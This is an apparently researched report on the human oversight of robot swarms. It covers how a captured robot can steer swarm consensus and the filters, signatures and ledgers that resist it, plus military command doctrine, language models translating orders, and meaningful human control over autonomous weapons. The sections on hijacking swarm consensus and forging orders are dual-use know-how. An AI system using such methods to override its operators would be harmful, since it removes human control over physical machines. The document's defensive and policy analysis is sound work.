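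Terrain also affects how much harm a failed robot does. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports simulations in which 5 to 20 robots collected resources and 20 to 60 percent of the robots had faults. On open ground, a robot with failed motors had little or no effect on the others, but in corridors it could block their way. Faults also did more harm when the robots had to maintain links to a fixed point. An operator's command post is such a point. If the search robots relay its signals along a chain, a fault in one of them can affect every robot farther out.

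An operator who supervises each robot has the best chance of finding an anchor, a robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works. The operator could order it to switch off its radio, which would make the fault fairly harmless. Winfield and Nembrini suggest automating this by having robots identify and isolate a partly failed neighbor, much like an immune response. An operator who commands the group as a whole may see only that the swarm is slow. A veto doesn't help, because it only stops plans the swarm announces, and a motor failure isn't one. If the operator steers through leaders, a leader with dead motors may hold its followers in place, but the operator has only five leaders to watch and should notice quickly.

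### How one captured robot can steer the rest

A captured robot may move normally and send false reports. In many swarms, the robots agree on a heading or other number by repeatedly averaging their own values with their neighbors'. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites proofs that under this rule, a single robot can bring all the others to any value by keeping its own fixed at that value.

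Suppose 99 search robots are heading north, at 0 degrees, and a captured one keeps reporting 90 degrees. If every robot hears all the others, each round of averaging closes 1 percent of the remaining gap. The swarm is heading northeast after 69 rounds and almost due east after 600, which takes ten minutes at one round per second. So an enemy can redirect some entire decentralized swarms by capturing one robot, even if they have no human attachment point.

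LeBlanc and colleagues analyze a filter against this. The designer picks a number F, the most misbehaving neighbors that any robot should have to tolerate. In each round, a robot does the following:

1. It sorts the values it receives from its neighbors.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F lowest in the same way.
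4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With F = 1, a robot heading 10 degrees that receives headings of 8, 9, 11, 12 and 90 from its neighbors discards the 8 and the 90. Its new heading is 10.5 degrees, compared with about 23 without the filter. The robot doesn't need to identify the captured neighbor. As long as no robot has more than F misbehaving neighbors, the working robots' values stay within their initial range.

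The filter also discards good information, so the robots need many links. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot hears everyone in its own group and two robots in the other. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since removing any four robots would not split it. But if the groups start with different values and F is 2, they never agree, even with no captured robots, because each robot discards the two values from the other group as extremes.

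The filter therefore needs a stricter property, which LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbors outside that group. Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, note that r = 2F + 1 is enough when each robot has at most F misbehaving neighbors that send everyone the same false value. For F = 2, this condition requires a 5-robust network, which will be hard to maintain among robots spread along a valley.

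### Why the filter can discard the operator's orders

A leader is useful because it can take the swarm somewhere it would not have gone by itself, and the filter is meant to prevent that. If 99 search robots are heading roughly north and the operator turns one leader east, its neighbors discard its heading because it is the extreme value.

Usevitch and Panagou prove that a swarm using this filter needs at least F + 1 leaders for the leaders to bring it to any value they choose. With F = 2, a robot that hears three leaders report the same heading can discard two of the reports but has to use the third. This alone isn't enough for the whole swarm. Yuan and Ishii (2024), in *Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays*, allow for captured leaders and show that the swarm then needs at least 2F + 1 leaders and that each follower must hear at least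 2F + 1 robots. Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee success.

So the search swarm's five leaders could tolerate at most two captured robots near any one follower. If an enemy gathered 20 captured robots around one follower, F would have to be 20, and the swarm would need at least 41 leaders. That would remove most of the advantage of steering a few robots instead of all of them.

Relaying messages reduces the number of links needed. In one of Yuan and Ishii's example networks, letting messages travel two hops instead of one had the same effect as adding four links. Lee and Panagou's *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) aims for only partial agreement. The leaders declare themselves active, and a follower becomes active once at least 2F + 1 of its neighbors are. Active followers apply the filter, and the others keep their last value. If the leaders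 hold a constant value, every follower that keeps becoming active eventually reaches it. Captured robots can still affect which followers take part by misreporting whether they are active.

Keeping the last value is safe if the value is a meeting point, but if it is a heading, a poorly connected drone keeps flying in the same direction.

### Proving where an order came from

Robots could obey the operator's leader without weakening the filter if they could identify it with certainty. Yuan and Ishii (2025), in *Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries*, assume a leader that is secure against attack and known to the robots that hear it directly. Robots that don't hear it directly filter what they receive. If the network is robust enough and the followers know the target's maximum speed, they can track a moving target within a limited error. But if an enemy captures this leader, the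 robots that trust it have no protection.

Digital signatures are the usual way to identify a sender. The operator's station signs each order with a secret key. Every robot has the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Capturing a search robot therefore doesn't let an enemy forge the operator's orders or alter one while passing it on. The captured robot could still block an order. It could also repeat an old one, so each order needs a serial number or an expiry time.

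Signatures suit group commands and stop orders, which are messages. They are less useful for leaders that the other robots follow by watching, because a robot can't sign its motion. A signature also shows only who sent a report, so a captured robot can still sign a false one with its own key.

### Agreeing through a shared ledger

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tried to remove a robot's influence once its reports looked false. "Byzantine" robots are ones that don't behave as intended, because of a fault or an attack. The swarm had to estimate how much of a black-and-white floor was white. Each robot kept a copy of a shared ledger and exchanged updates with robots within 10 centimeters.

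Sending an estimate costs a robot tokens. A program on the ledger rejects estimates that are too far from the rest and pays robots for those it accepts. Every robot also receives a basic income of tokens, but less and less often. Robots that keep sending bad estimates therefore run out of tokens and can no longer affect the result.

Strobel and colleagues had 24 real robots estimate the percentage of white tiles, which was 25 percent. Up to nine of the robots were harmful and always reported zero. Even with nine harmful robots, the median error was below 2.2 percentage points. In swarms of 8 to 24 robots, a quarter of them harmful, it was below 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 for plain averaging. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, it was below 3 points. Harmful robots slowed agreement. The real-robot results come from five runs per setting.

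The ledger took up 73.6 megabytes after ten simulated hours with 120 robots, which is small enough for simple robots. Every robot also stores a signed record of all the messages, so investigators could recover a mission's history from one surviving robot.

This method would need changes for a search. If one robot finds an injured person and 99 report nothing, the outlier is the correct report. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter attackers could get around their program. In one run, two working robots earned much less than the others because their first estimates were poor. A majority of the robots must also agree on the state of the ledger, so the 20 search robots behind the ridge couldn't confirm new entries until they regained contact.

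All these swarms had a fixed membership. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) studies the harder case of swarms that robots can join. An organization run by programs on a ledger controls access. The experiments with real robots were about keeping harmful robots from taking over a healthy swarm, and included "naive" and "smart" attackers. Each of the four setups was run only once, so the results don't show how reliable the method is.

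### What an attacker gains from each attachment point

The more readily robots obey one source, the more an enemy can do by capturing it. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (2019) treats misbehaving robots as rival "leaders" that try to draw the others toward harmful values. If an operator can guide 100 robots through five leaders, an enemy may be able to do the same with five captured robots. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) warns that attackers may manipulate the leaders themselves. An explicit leader is a more valuable target than a tacit leader or a stakeholder because the other robots copy it directly.

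When the operator supervises each robot, a captured robot has little direct influence on the others but can waste the operator's time. If each captured robot reports a false survivor once a minute and each report takes 20 seconds to check, three of them keep one operator fully occupied. Twenty would take up nearly all the time of the seven operators the search needs under this arrangement.

Group command carries the greatest risk because one forged order can redirect all 100 robots at once. An enemy with a stolen signing key could do this even if the robots have no central planner, contrary to Scharre's argument.

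An enemy who takes over a veto can stop the swarm but can't choose where it goes. Stopping a search might still lead to a death. The enemy could also block the operator's objections, but the swarm would then do only what it had already planned.

Designers can limit the damage by requiring more proof for more dangerous orders. For example, the search robots could stop if any one operator signed the order, but cross the search boundary only if two operators signed it. An enemy with one stolen key could then halt the search, but couldn't send the robots across the flooded road.

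## Whether command doctrine written for people fits machines

Armies have long had to deal with broken contact. One solution is for the commander to explain a task's purpose before contact is lost, so that subordinates can act sensibly when new orders stop arriving. If this worked for machines, the operator of the 100 search robots would have less reason to worry about the 20 behind the ridge.

### What mission command requires

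Mission command is the doctrine of telling subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and letting them choose the method. It goes back to *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics", in the Prussian and later German armies. According to Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (2024), the US Army built it into its doctrine in the 1980s, the Marine Corps adopted it in its reforms after the Vietnam War, and the Navy and Air Force followed only after 2010. Britain, Germany and other NATO members teach it too.

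The Air Force had reasons to hold out. A bomber on a long flight may need fuel from a tanker under one command and directions from a radar plane under another, so someone has to coordinate all three. The Air Force also remembered the 1943 defeat at Kasserine Pass, which some blamed partly on dividing American aircraft among ground commanders. Both services changed course largely because they expected China or Russia to disrupt their communications in a war.

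The most important part of an order under mission command is the commander's intent: why the operation is necessary, what the situation should be at the end, and what limits apply. Subordinates usually also need to know the intent of the commander two levels above them, so they can still serve the larger purpose if their own task stops making sense. The U.S. Army asks them for "disciplined initiative", meaning they may depart from the plan only in ways that serve the intent.

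Mission command depends on a shared understanding of the situation and on mutual trust. A commander who doubts a subordinate's judgment writes longer and more detailed orders, and a subordinate who expects to be blamed waits for instructions. People build that trust by working closely together. Kikuchi gives this as the reason the Marine Corps is often thought to practice mission command better than the much larger Army.

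A human search team might receive an order that doesn't specify who searches where: "Find the two missing hikers before dark, because it will freeze tonight. Stay off the flooded road, and keep the landing site clear for the helicopter."

### Direct control and agreed procedures

Militaries also have two main methods of keeping units out of each other's way. Under direct control, which American airspace doctrine calls positive control, a controller tracks each aircraft and tells it where to go. Under procedural control, everyone agrees in advance on zones, altitudes, times and rules, and then follows them without further instructions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a fighter crew that searches an assigned "box" for targets nobody has located yet.

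Suppose the search robots have to share a narrow footbridge. An operator using direct control tells robot 14 to wait while robot 15 crosses. With a procedure, eastbound robots may cross only in even-numbered minutes and westbound only in odd ones. The procedure needs no radio link and works for any number of robots, but a robot that just misses its turn waits a minute even if the bridge is empty. A robot whose clock is a minute off will meet others coming the other way.

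Direct control is closest to supervising each robot. Procedures fit several placements, since the operator can set a boundary or a timetable before launch and then command the group, steer through leaders or keep a veto. Mission command is most like commanding the whole group while leaving the robots an unusually wide choice of methods. The naval practice of command by negation is the model for the veto. Steering through leaders resembles passing orders through sergeants, except that a sergeant can explain the order to the squad, while a leader robot that the others follow by watching passes on only its motion.

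### The case for treating a swarm like a unit

Scharre's example is the American paratroopers who dropped into Normandy in June 1944. Many landed far from their planned zones and officers. They formed small groups with whoever was nearby and fought using simple guidance they all knew. No one directed all the groups, yet together they advanced the plan, much as robots with shared local rules can cover a valley without a central planner.

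Mission command traditionally concerns the relationship between a commander and subordinates. Kikuchi suggests that it may expand to include "horizontal" cooperation, in which units that have lost their common superior coordinate with one another. This would bring the doctrine closer to how a consensus swarm already works.

The doctrine also prepares commanders to accept less certainty. Kikuchi cites the military historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that centralizing decisions increases certainty at the top and reduces it at the bottom, while decentralizing them requires headquarters to accept more uncertainty. The operator of a decentralized swarm must likewise accept more uncertainty than one who controls it centrally.

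Robots have some advantages over soldiers. They don't hold back for fear of blame, and they don't need months together to learn common rules, because they can all run the same software. If a limit is easy to check, such as a line on a map, a working robot with a good position fix will respect it even when a tired or angry person might not. But the same software can also make all 100 robots commit the same mistake at once.

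### What a subordinate can do that a search robot can't

The guidance at Normandy could be simple because the paratroopers had trained for the invasion and knew its purpose, so a short instruction reminded them of much more than it said. A flocking rule is short because the robots have no such knowledge for it to draw on.

Suppose the two hikers walk into the village at noon. A human team that hears the news stops searching because the purpose of its order has been achieved, but the robots keep searching until they receive a new order or run out of power. If the team finds fresh footprints leading out of the search area, it will follow them or call in to ask whether it should. A robot with a rule against crossing the boundary will turn around unless a programmer anticipated this case.

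People can also ask what an unclear order means before carrying it out, and this often leads to the order being fixed. They can refuse an order that is plainly criminal or based on a mistake, a last check that an obedient machine doesn't provide. A court can punish a subordinate who abuses the freedom that mission command gives. The prospect of punishment affects how people use their discretion, which is part of why a commander can delegate safely. No penalty would change how a search robot behaves, so the commander has to rely on testing beforehand and on limits that the software enforces.

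In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli considered it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill", although simpler ones such as "go to this location and take some pictures" already worked in tests. Language models have since weakened part of this objection. A model can infer the purpose of such an order, flag it as ambiguous or withhold it from the robots. But the model usually runs in one place and directs the robots from there. If jamming cuts them off from it, they lose the ability to interpret an order's purpose just when a human unit would fall back on the commander's intent.

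Standing operating procedures, which prescribe what to do in routine situations, may be a better model for most swarms than mission command. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare them to a robot's stored library of behaviors. Both make responses more predictable but fail in situations nobody wrote a procedure for.

### Human command and machine control

NATO defines command and control separately, although soldiers often use the phrase as if it meant one thing. The distinction is roughly between deciding what to do and deciding how to do it. Command is the authority to direct and coordinate forces. Control is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organizations, and it includes responsibility for carrying out orders.

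Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use this distinction to place swarms in the military hierarchy. Before a launch, people set the objectives, gather intelligence, choose targets and weapons, and decide on the conditions. Once a person orders the deployment, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest, one could argue that the swarm itself exercises tactical control over its members, meaning the detailed local direction of their movements.

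For the search robots, the operator would command by choosing the valley, the deadline and the boundary. The swarm would exercise tactical control by deciding which robot takes which gully and how the robots pass one another. This division describes well who does the work, and it relieves the operator of decisions that no one can make for 100 robots at once. It also shows that the operator is not the only person who influences the search, since an analyst can shape it before any robot moves by marking one ravine as unlikely.

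The word "authority" fits a swarm poorly because a lieutenant who receives tactical control from a captain also becomes answerable for using it well. A swarm can direct its members, but it can't take on responsibility, which stays with the people who designed, launched and supervised it. A commander who lets a swarm control its own movement is still to blame for a collision. Delegating movement while keeping control of force also gets harder when the two are closely linked, since the route a drone picks to a target may also determine who is underneath when it explodes.

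### Language models as translators

The commander still has to turn an intention into instructions that robots can follow. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say it is hard to design a command language that is precise enough for a machine and simple enough for someone who doesn't program. A language model could do the translation, and several recent experiments measured how often the translation is wrong.

*GenSwarm (2025)* uses language models to write the robots' control programs. Across 1,000 trials on ten tasks, including flocking, exploring and encircling, it succeeded 81 percent of the time on average. Ambiguous instructions caused more failures, and even detailed ones didn't guarantee success.

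A stricter method lets the model choose only from behaviors the robots already have. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) had a model arrange approved actions and conditions into a behavior tree, a branching plan that the robots follow step by step. A separate program then rejected any tree with faulty structure or an unapproved action. They gave a small model extra training on 2,063 artificial examples and tested it on 50 new commands. After this training, 72 percent of its trees passed when the prompt contained no worked example, 92 percent with one and 98 percent with two. Before it, the figures were 0, 86 and 94 percent.

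Passing this check means that the robots can run the plan, but the plan may still be wrong. One test scenario asked the robots to detect a target and freeze after reaching it. A tree that made them freeze before reaching it could also pass.

Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, let models run whole missions with ten simulated drones. The user described the mission, and the model read the drones' positions, sent each one commands and adjusted as it went. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table shows the success rates of the four larger models.

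| Model | Cover an area, with a planning tool | Form a star | Collect readings and decide whether to irrigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, never fully succeeded at the irrigation task. This matters for a decentralized design because small models are the most likely to fit on each robot.

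Many failures had little to do with understanding the order. In the coverage task, GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places but then didn't land them all and switch off their motors. The star task was deliberately hard because it sent drones to distant positions, which made their paths likely to cross. With only ten runs per task, chance can also affect the rates a lot. Stronger models have come out since, so the rates will become outdated sooner than the kinds of error.

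Language models can also fly real aircraft. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control (2026)*, models from five providers received a single message telling them to take off, choose a random direction, move one meter and land. All ten pairings of a model with a GPS-guided drone succeeded at least once, over twenty attempts in total, but each flight involved only one drone.

None of this tests a decentralized swarm run by language models. In Iannoli and colleagues' system, one central agent commands every drone.

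### Supervising the translation or the swarm

When software translates the operator's orders for the robots, it may mistranslate an order, or the robots may fail to carry out a correctly translated one. If the search robots stay out of the valley's north fork, the operator can't tell from the map whether the translator left the fork out of the search area or the robots failed to spread out. Rewording the order won't help in the second case.

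Watching the robots isn't enough to catch a bad translation or decision. In the irrigation task, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the sensor readings in 90 percent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 percent. Someone watching the drones would have seen a well-flown mission in most of those runs. The rule was simply to irrigate if average humidity was low or average temperature was high, but GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it shouldn't, and DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to when it should.

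Small error rates also add up. If the software translates 95 percent of orders correctly and the operator gives 20 orders during a search, the chance that all 20 are translated correctly is about 36 percent.

The operator should therefore check important translations before the robots act on them. Asking the model to repeat the order in words is a weak check, because it may write "searching the east bank" while sending coordinates for the west bank. Drawing the search area on the map from the coordinates the robots will receive would reveal the mistake. Conditions are harder to display. If the order is to hold position until a threat crosses a line, the map can show the line but not what the software will count as a threat.

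People also need to be able to bypass the translator. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios (2026)* describes a system in which an operator can correct the robots' object identifications, such as when the software labeled a disinfectant bottle as a fire extinguisher. The operator can also trigger a robot's skills directly, as when a four-legged robot found a leaking container and the operator started the repair. The search swarm should have a dedicated stop button, so that stopping it doesn't depend on how well someone phrases the order.

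### What militaries are building now

In February 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the U.S. Navy's highest-ranking officer, proposed that a group of ships have a commander for robots alongside its other specialized warfare commanders. This officer would know how to use packages of unmanned vehicles "to achieve the mission outcomes that the strike group commander may want", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026). The Navy currently divides these vehicles by where they operate, so the submarine force oversees underwater vehicles and the aviation force oversees drones, but one mission may need several kinds.

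Caudle's proposal would put a robotics commander between the strike group commander and the machines, and mission command would still apply between the two commanders. The robotics commander could ask what the strike group commander wanted, refuse an unlawful order, and choose a suitable way to control each swarm. Caudle stressed that "we're not there yet" and told reporters that the idea was only about two weeks old, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its 'unmanned dilemma'* (2026). He didn't specify who would approve or stop a robot's strike.

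The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is an attempt to build software that translates a commander's intent into instructions for many vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit launched it in January as a contest with up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads a partner organization, wanted commanders to use plain language about "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is close to what an order contains under mission command. He also wanted the human, as "the ethical decision maker", always to understand what the system is doing and why, though the reasons will be difficult to understand in a swarm whose behavior is emergent.

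Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the contest's guidance. One puts vehicles 1 to 5 in a particular formation, which is closer to direct control. Another tells them to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which is a procedure with a condition. Neither gives a purpose. The guidance also requires the software to work over an unreliable link and to show operators accurately what they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator would make such an assumption if the display still showed 100 green dots after contact was lost with 20 robots.

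In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program, which lets one operator direct a mixed fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The announcement covers how the operator assigns and manages tasks, but not who approves a strike. Software that plans for the whole fleet centralizes the system, as the dispatcher did in the OFFSET trials, even if the vehicles choose their own routes.

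Some participants want to keep the translator away from decisions about force. OpenAI's technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, with no role in targeting, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). That separation may be hard to maintain. If a commander says "hit the building by the bridge" and there are two buildings there, the software that turns the phrase into coordinates chooses the target unless it asks which one the commander means. Strachan warns in *Team Players* that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and argues that any authority they receive should be explicit, limited and reversible.

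Swarm Forge, an American experiment in January 2026, used a simpler arrangement in which one "brain" drone led three explosive drones. The explosive drones struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone identified what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts could be true if the operator chose the tanks and the leader drone recognized them, but they give very different impressions of who made the decision.

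Ukraine has the most combat experience. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a command center where software helps choose the best-placed drone by its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator then confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. However, they develop such systems themselves, and a supported mission need not have involved a swarm. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (January 2026) still described Ukrainian units as operating one drone at a time.

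| System | Who sets the task | Who approves a strike | Who can stop it | Decentralized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed Navy robotics commander | The strike group commander, through the robotics commander | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on the vehicles |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | One operator | Not announced | The operator can order vehicles to hold while the link works | No, the software plans for the fleet |
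| Swarm Forge | One operator | The operator, by designating targets | Not announced | No, one drone leads |
| Ukrainian systems that Fink and Westlake describe | The military unit | The operator | The operator, before the decision to engage | Partly, since drones can divide tasks when links fail |

None of the four is clearly a decentralized swarm in the strict sense. The Ukrainian systems come closest, with the operator deciding whether to engage and the software working out much of the rest. Fink and Westlake warn that once drones enter contested airspace and lose contact, people may have little chance to correct bad intelligence. The operator's approval then rests on what was known before the link failed, and a vehicle that was carrying soldiers at that point may be carrying the wounded an hour later.

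American forces are also changing who is responsible for these machines. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 and that the Pentagon aims to establish it by October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary laws. Hegseth also announced new military specialties and career paths for people who work with autonomous systems. Mission command took the services decades to adopt, and it depends on people who know one another's judgment well. Operators who spend years with the same swarms could similarly learn which tasks they can safely leave to the machines, though a software update could immediately make some of that experience outdated.

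## Whether a person must judge each use of force

It matters little which search robot takes which gully, but when a swarm picks its own targets, its choices determine who gets hurt. Suppose the operator has 100 armed drones instead of search robots and orders them to destroy the tanks in the valley. The drones find the tanks and divide them among themselves by bidding.

Some governments, lawyers and campaigners hold that a person must judge each attack, or at least each target in its surroundings. The operator would then have to deal with targets individually during an attack, even if the drones flew as a group the rest of the time. Others hold that a person can judge earlier, by limiting where, when, how often and against what the swarm may strike. The operator could then command the whole group, or let it act and keep a veto.

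### What "meaningful human control" means

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much human judgment the use of a weapon requires. The term first appeared in 2013 in a report by Article 36, a British campaign group. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, lists the report's three elements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
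- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A veto falls short of the second element, because the drones strike if the operator does nothing.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it was vague. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) describes how it let governments discuss control without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous. They then failed to agree on what "meaningful" meant. The Dutch government argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. The strictest proposals allowed weapons no autonomy at all, which would also rule out Israel's Iron Dome and similar defenses against incoming shells and missiles, whose legality hardly anyone disputes.

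Amoroso and Tamburrini reject both extremes and give three reasons for keeping a person involved. First, a person can catch mistakes that a machine would not. Image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches in tests designed to fool them. A weapon could therefore make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still make some that any soldier would avoid. Second, a person can stand trial for a war crime. Third, they argue that the decision to kill someone should come from a moral agent, because otherwise nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

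The first reason gets weaker as recognition improves, but the third would apply even to a swarm that never hit the wrong target. The philosopher Susanne Burri doubts the third reason, arguing that a robot that follows its program shows its target no more disrespect than a lion shows its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that Burri confuses checking whether a target is legitimate with weighing the value of a life.

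Trabucco objects to the standard on other grounds. The law of armed conflict doesn't explicitly require human control, only that armies use their weapons lawfully, and requiring someone to approve every strike sacrifices much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. It also limits scale, since one person who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve at most 180 strikes an hour. That limit is a drawback for an army, but some campaigners see it as a benefit. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) reports fears that armed mini-drones in nearly unlimited numbers could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction".

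### A graded proposal

Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the amount of control with the weapon and its use. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the person and the software do | Where the proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
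| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By exception, for targets that people chose during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks unless a person objects | By exception, for purely defensive weapons aimed at objects |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still traceable to a person |

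Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and governments would have to agree internationally on each exception. Swarming is a reason for more control because it can make a weapon's behavior less predictable. A person would therefore normally have to choose the 100 drones' targets, and a veto over an attacking swarm would not be enough.

The swarm could still coordinate. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss guided missiles that a person fires together at a particular line of tanks, and that then decide among themselves which missile hits which tank. They attribute the choice of targets to the person who fired. They are warier of the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked. The operator must believe there are valid targets in the box, but the missile picks them. An early version had only this mode, which didn't fit the rules of engagement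 in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

### Limits set before launch

Trabucco begins with an imagined strike. A drone alerts its operators that a vehicle carrying enemy fighters will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone receives neither approval nor rejection and fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants.

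Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers had set the boundaries of the system's behavior, and a planner had authorized strikes in remote areas. In this case, someone must also have designed the drone to fire without an answer from the operator. The display's wording also matters, because an operator may respond differently to "95 percent likely to be the enemy" than to a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians.

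The argument shows that the last operator's control depends on earlier decisions, but not that those decisions can replace it. The planner who allowed strikes in remote areas never saw the vehicle. Trabucco doesn't claim that control at every stage amounts to meaningful human control, and doubts that supervision counts as such control when the operator can't keep pace. An operator is more likely to fall behind when supervising a swarm.

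The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives judgment made in advance a larger role, but on strict terms. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each time a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. Lawyers disagree about this, and one alternative is to treat the whole operation as a single attack. On the ICRC's reading, whoever launches the 100 drones must judge in advance every strike they could make, anywhere in the area and at any time until they stop, which is possible only if the drones operate within tight limits.

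Suppose the drones search 4 square kilometers for 30 minutes, and one civilian truck enters each square kilometer every ten minutes. The drones then encounter 12 trucks. If they mistake one truck in a hundred for a tank, the chance of at least one mistake is about 11 percent. Reducing the search to 1 square kilometer and ten minutes leaves one truck and a 1 percent chance of a mistake. The real risk could be higher, because all the drones run the same software and may misread the same kind of truck.

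The type of target matters as much as the area. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that is carrying soldiers when a drone launches may be carrying civilians by the time the drone arrives. People's status can change in seconds, and a sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoot.

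A decentralized swarm can enforce some of these limits more easily than others. Each drone can check the boundary against its own position and the deadline against its own clock, so neither check needs a radio link. A limit on the number of strikes is harder to enforce because no drone keeps count for the whole swarm. Suppose the operator allows 20 strikes, and after ten of them the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate. Each group may then carry out the remaining ten, for a total of 30. Arming only 20 of the drones, with one charge each, would enforce the limit without communication.

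### When the swarm divides the targets

Suppose there are 20 tanks in the valley and the operator needs 20 seconds to examine each one. What the operator has approved depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the operator approved | On what information | What the swarm decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of targets | 20 particular tanks | A picture of each tank before launch | Which drone hits which tank, and when |
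| A veto with 60 seconds' notice | Nothing expressly, but the operator didn't object | Time to look at three of the 20 | What counts as a tank, and which drone hits it |
| A box on the map | Any tank in the box for the next ten minutes | What people knew about the area at launch | What counts as a tank, which drone hits it, and when |

The list takes the operator 400 seconds. It comes closest to satisfying the view that a person must judge each target, because the swarm decides only how to carry out the attack. But an ambulance may have stopped beside a tank since the operator looked at the picture, so for planned attacks at level 3, Amoroso and Tamburrini want someone to confirm that nothing important has changed.

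The veto gives the weakest control of the three if people have set no other limits. The operator would need 400 seconds' notice to examine all 20 targets, and with that much time might as well approve each one. The box would satisfy the Dutch view. The ICRC would accept it only if there were no civilians in the box and someone could supervise the drones and stop them.

How the drones divide the tanks usually makes little moral difference unless the division goes wrong. Suppose a lost message leads two drones to claim the same tank. The first disables it, the crew climbs out with raised hands, and the second drone arrives 30 seconds later. Both drones followed their rules, but the operator approved an attack on a tank, not on people who were surrendering. Requiring new permission for a second strike on any target would help, but only if the second drone can tell that the first has struck.

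The ICRC warns that a swarm of autonomous weapons that target people could keep striking soldiers who are already wounded or surrendering, leaving no survivors. Depending on the circumstances, this could violate the ban on denying quarter.

### Who answers for what the swarm does

Suppose the twelfth of the 20 targets was a civilian truck, and the operator had 60 seconds to veto each strike. The log contains 20 announcements and no objections. Investigators could easily conclude that the operator let the strike happen, although nobody could have examined that target in time. The operator may not have chosen the time limit or known how often the software mistook trucks for tanks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position.

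Emergent behavior makes this kind of blame more likely. After an ordinary accident, investigators can look for a broken part or a faulty instruction, but in a swarm, every drone may have worked correctly and followed a rule that seemed sensible on its own. The person who held the stop button is then the easiest to blame, even if no one could have foreseen the behavior and it ended before a stop order could arrive.

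Conversely, there may be nobody to hold responsible for a death, because criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge for a war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that a commander could say the weapon made a bizarre error, the programmers that they had only a small part in the decision, and the testers that they could not try every battlefield.

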